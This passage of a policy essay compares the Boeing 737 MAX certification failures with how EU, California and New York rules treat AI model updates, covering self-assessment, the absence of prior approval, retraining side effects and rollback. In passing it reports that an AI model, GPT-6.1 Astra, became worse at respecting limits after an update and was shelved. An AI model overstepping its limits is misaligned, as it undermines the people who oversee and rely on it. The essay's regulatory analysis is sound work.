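Boeing had a strong financial reason to keep the MAX close to the older 737, as its contract with Southwest showed.

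AI developers usually have the opposite incentive in their marketing, because they want customers to believe that the new model is much better. A company that advertises a large jump in ability would struggle to argue that it had made only a minor modification. Large developers already publish system cards for many releases, so in California or New York they would save little by calling a substantial update a small one.

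The EU's relief for "similarly safe or safer" models could be worth more to a developer. Avoiding outside evaluation might save weeks before a launch and keep independent testers from finding unflattering results. Developers also have to claim less than Boeing did, because they can advertise a model as more useful while arguing that it is no more dangerous. Both claims may be true, but abilities such as coding overlap with dangerous ones such as hacking, so regulators should look carefully at any company that makes both.

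Customers may also press developers for continuity between models. A business that has built its software around one model would probably like to switch to the next without testing everything again, much as airlines wanted to switch pilots between 737s. This is the weakest of the parallels with the MAX, because there is no known AI equivalent of the Southwest contract and no public evidence that a developer has called an update minor to avoid an assessment.

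### Assessors who work for the maker

Employees do much of the safety checking at AI companies, as they did at Boeing. In law, Boeing's representatives acted for the FAA, so the public could reasonably assume that a regulator backed their findings. An AI developer's testers act only for their employer, so the public is less likely to mistake their work for a government's, but their independence is no better protected.

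One way for a company to meet the EU code's requirements on independence is to put a senior executive with no responsibility for research or products in charge of monitoring risk. The code's signs of a healthy culture include incentives for unbiased assessment, and anonymous surveys in which staff report that they are comfortable raising concerns. Boeing's 2016 survey is a warning about relying on such measures, because nearly all respondents knew how to report undue pressure but many still worried about the consequences.

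Outside evaluators are a stronger check. Under the code, when they test a model after its release, the developer may not retaliate against them for their findings if they follow certain rules, and normally may not delay publication by more than 30 business days. Boeing's representatives had no comparable right to publish. California and New York only require large developers to disclose how much outside evaluators were involved, so a developer could comply by reporting that none were.

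AI companies' safety staff plausibly face pressure, since they work to launch dates and many have a financial stake in the company. But no survey figures like Boeing's have been published for the developers discussed here. Although the structural problem exists, there is much less evidence that it has distorted a particular assessment than there was for the MAX.

### No regulator has to approve the model

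The differences between the two industries matter at least as much as these parallels. An airline could not fly the MAX until the FAA had approved it, but none of the AI provisions described above requires a regulator to approve a model's safety before release.

Under the EU code, the AI Office receives the report by the time the model goes on sale. The Office can let a developer acting in good faith send the full report up to 15 business days late if it submits an interim version. For an update, the developer must share the new report within five business days of confirming it. California accepts a report published on the day of release. New York comes closest to requiring a licence. Its *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) bars large developers from operating in the state without a current disclosure statement on file, but they can meet this requirement by filing information, without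 a finding that the model is safe.

Calling an aircraft a derivative therefore reduces what the manufacturer must prove to a regulator, while calling an AI update minor mostly reduces what the developer must write down. A better definition of "substantially modified" would give the public more information but would not give anyone the power to refuse a release. OpenAI was applying its own standard when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026.

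The rules do have force. The Commission can impose fines, and a signatory to the code promises not to release a model whose systemic risks it has found unacceptable. But at release these controls rely on the developer's own judgment, and enforcement comes later. The FAA approved the MAX with the flaw in it, so prior approval is not always enough, though this does not mean AI would be safer without it.

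### Training leaves no clearly unaffected area

Engineers can often trace how a new aircraft part affects the parts around it, as they could have done with MCAS and the angle-of-attack sensor.

A neural network is harder to divide into parts than an aircraft. Further training can adjust weights throughout the network, so nobody can pick out a section and be confident that an update left its behavior unchanged. Training a model to write better code may also change how it follows instructions or describes its own work. GPT-6.1 Astra, which became more persistent but worse at respecting limits, is a possible example.

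This makes the exception for unaffected areas a bad template for AI. The Joint Authorities Technical Review favored a "top-down" approach, which starts from the whole product. That approach suits a retrained model better than it suits an aircraft. It would mean rerunning a broad set of tests after any further training, including tests of abilities the developer did not intend to change.

The EU code partly takes this approach, because its test is whether a model's capabilities and tendencies have changed, not which component the developer altered. But its permission to reuse assessments that are "still appropriate" should be read strictly. A study of how people use an older model may still be informative after retraining, but a test of how often that model disobeys instructions probably won't be.

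Some updates involve no training. If a developer changes only a filter, the weights stay the same, so the developer can reasonably keep test results for the model alone and retest the model and filter together. The distinction between changing the weights and changing the software around them is more useful than a version number, but none of the four sets of rules bases the need for a new assessment on it.

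### Developers can withdraw an update quickly

The MAX was out of service for 20 months because Boeing had to redesign the software, regulators had to approve it, and airlines had to modify aircraft and train pilots. An AI company that runs a model on its own computers can return users to the previous version, perhaps within hours, if it has kept that version available. The EU code lists restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model among the responses to an unacceptable risk.

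When a new version of an AI model gives worse medical answers or writes faulty code, the harm may be limited if the developer notices quickly. With an aircraft, the first clear sign of a dangerous fault may be a crash. This difference is a strong reason to accept lighter testing for some AI updates.

But being able to withdraw a model helps less with the harms these laws were mainly written to prevent. New York defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Turning off the model afterwards would not recover stolen data or erase instructions for a weapon. And if a developer has published the weights for anyone to download, it can't recall the copies.

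Withdrawing an update also depends on detecting the problem and deciding to act on it. Boeing knew for more than a year that the AOA Disagree message was missing and did not restore it. A company could likewise take months to decide to reverse an update, even if the reversal itself would take only hours.

### Full retesting can delay a correction

The older model usually stays in use while the developer tests its replacement. If a mandatory review had held back GPT-6.1 Sol for two months, users would have had the less reliable GPT-6 Sol for longer. A delay like that could matter even more for an update that blocks a method attackers use to get past a model's safeguards.

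Manufacturers make the same argument about aircraft. The AI rules are already somewhat flexible. California and New York let developers publish their reports at the same time as an update, so the laws need not delay it much. Under the EU code, an update that only makes a model safer might not undermine the existing safety case, and would then not need a new full assessment before release. But the wording is ambiguous, because the code also lists any material change in a model's tendencies among the things that could undermine the case.

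The code also provides for lighter tests, such as automated evaluations, at points the developer chooses in advance. A developer could use these to check an urgent fix for obvious side effects, and do a fuller assessment if the results were worrying. This seems better than a complete retest or no test, especially for a small change to a filter.

Exempting all corrections from a new assessment would go too far. MCAS was a correction, and it introduced a more serious danger than the one it addressed. Retraining an AI model to stop one kind of misbehavior could also create another. Urgency is a good reason to test a fix faster, but it is not evidence that the fix is safe.
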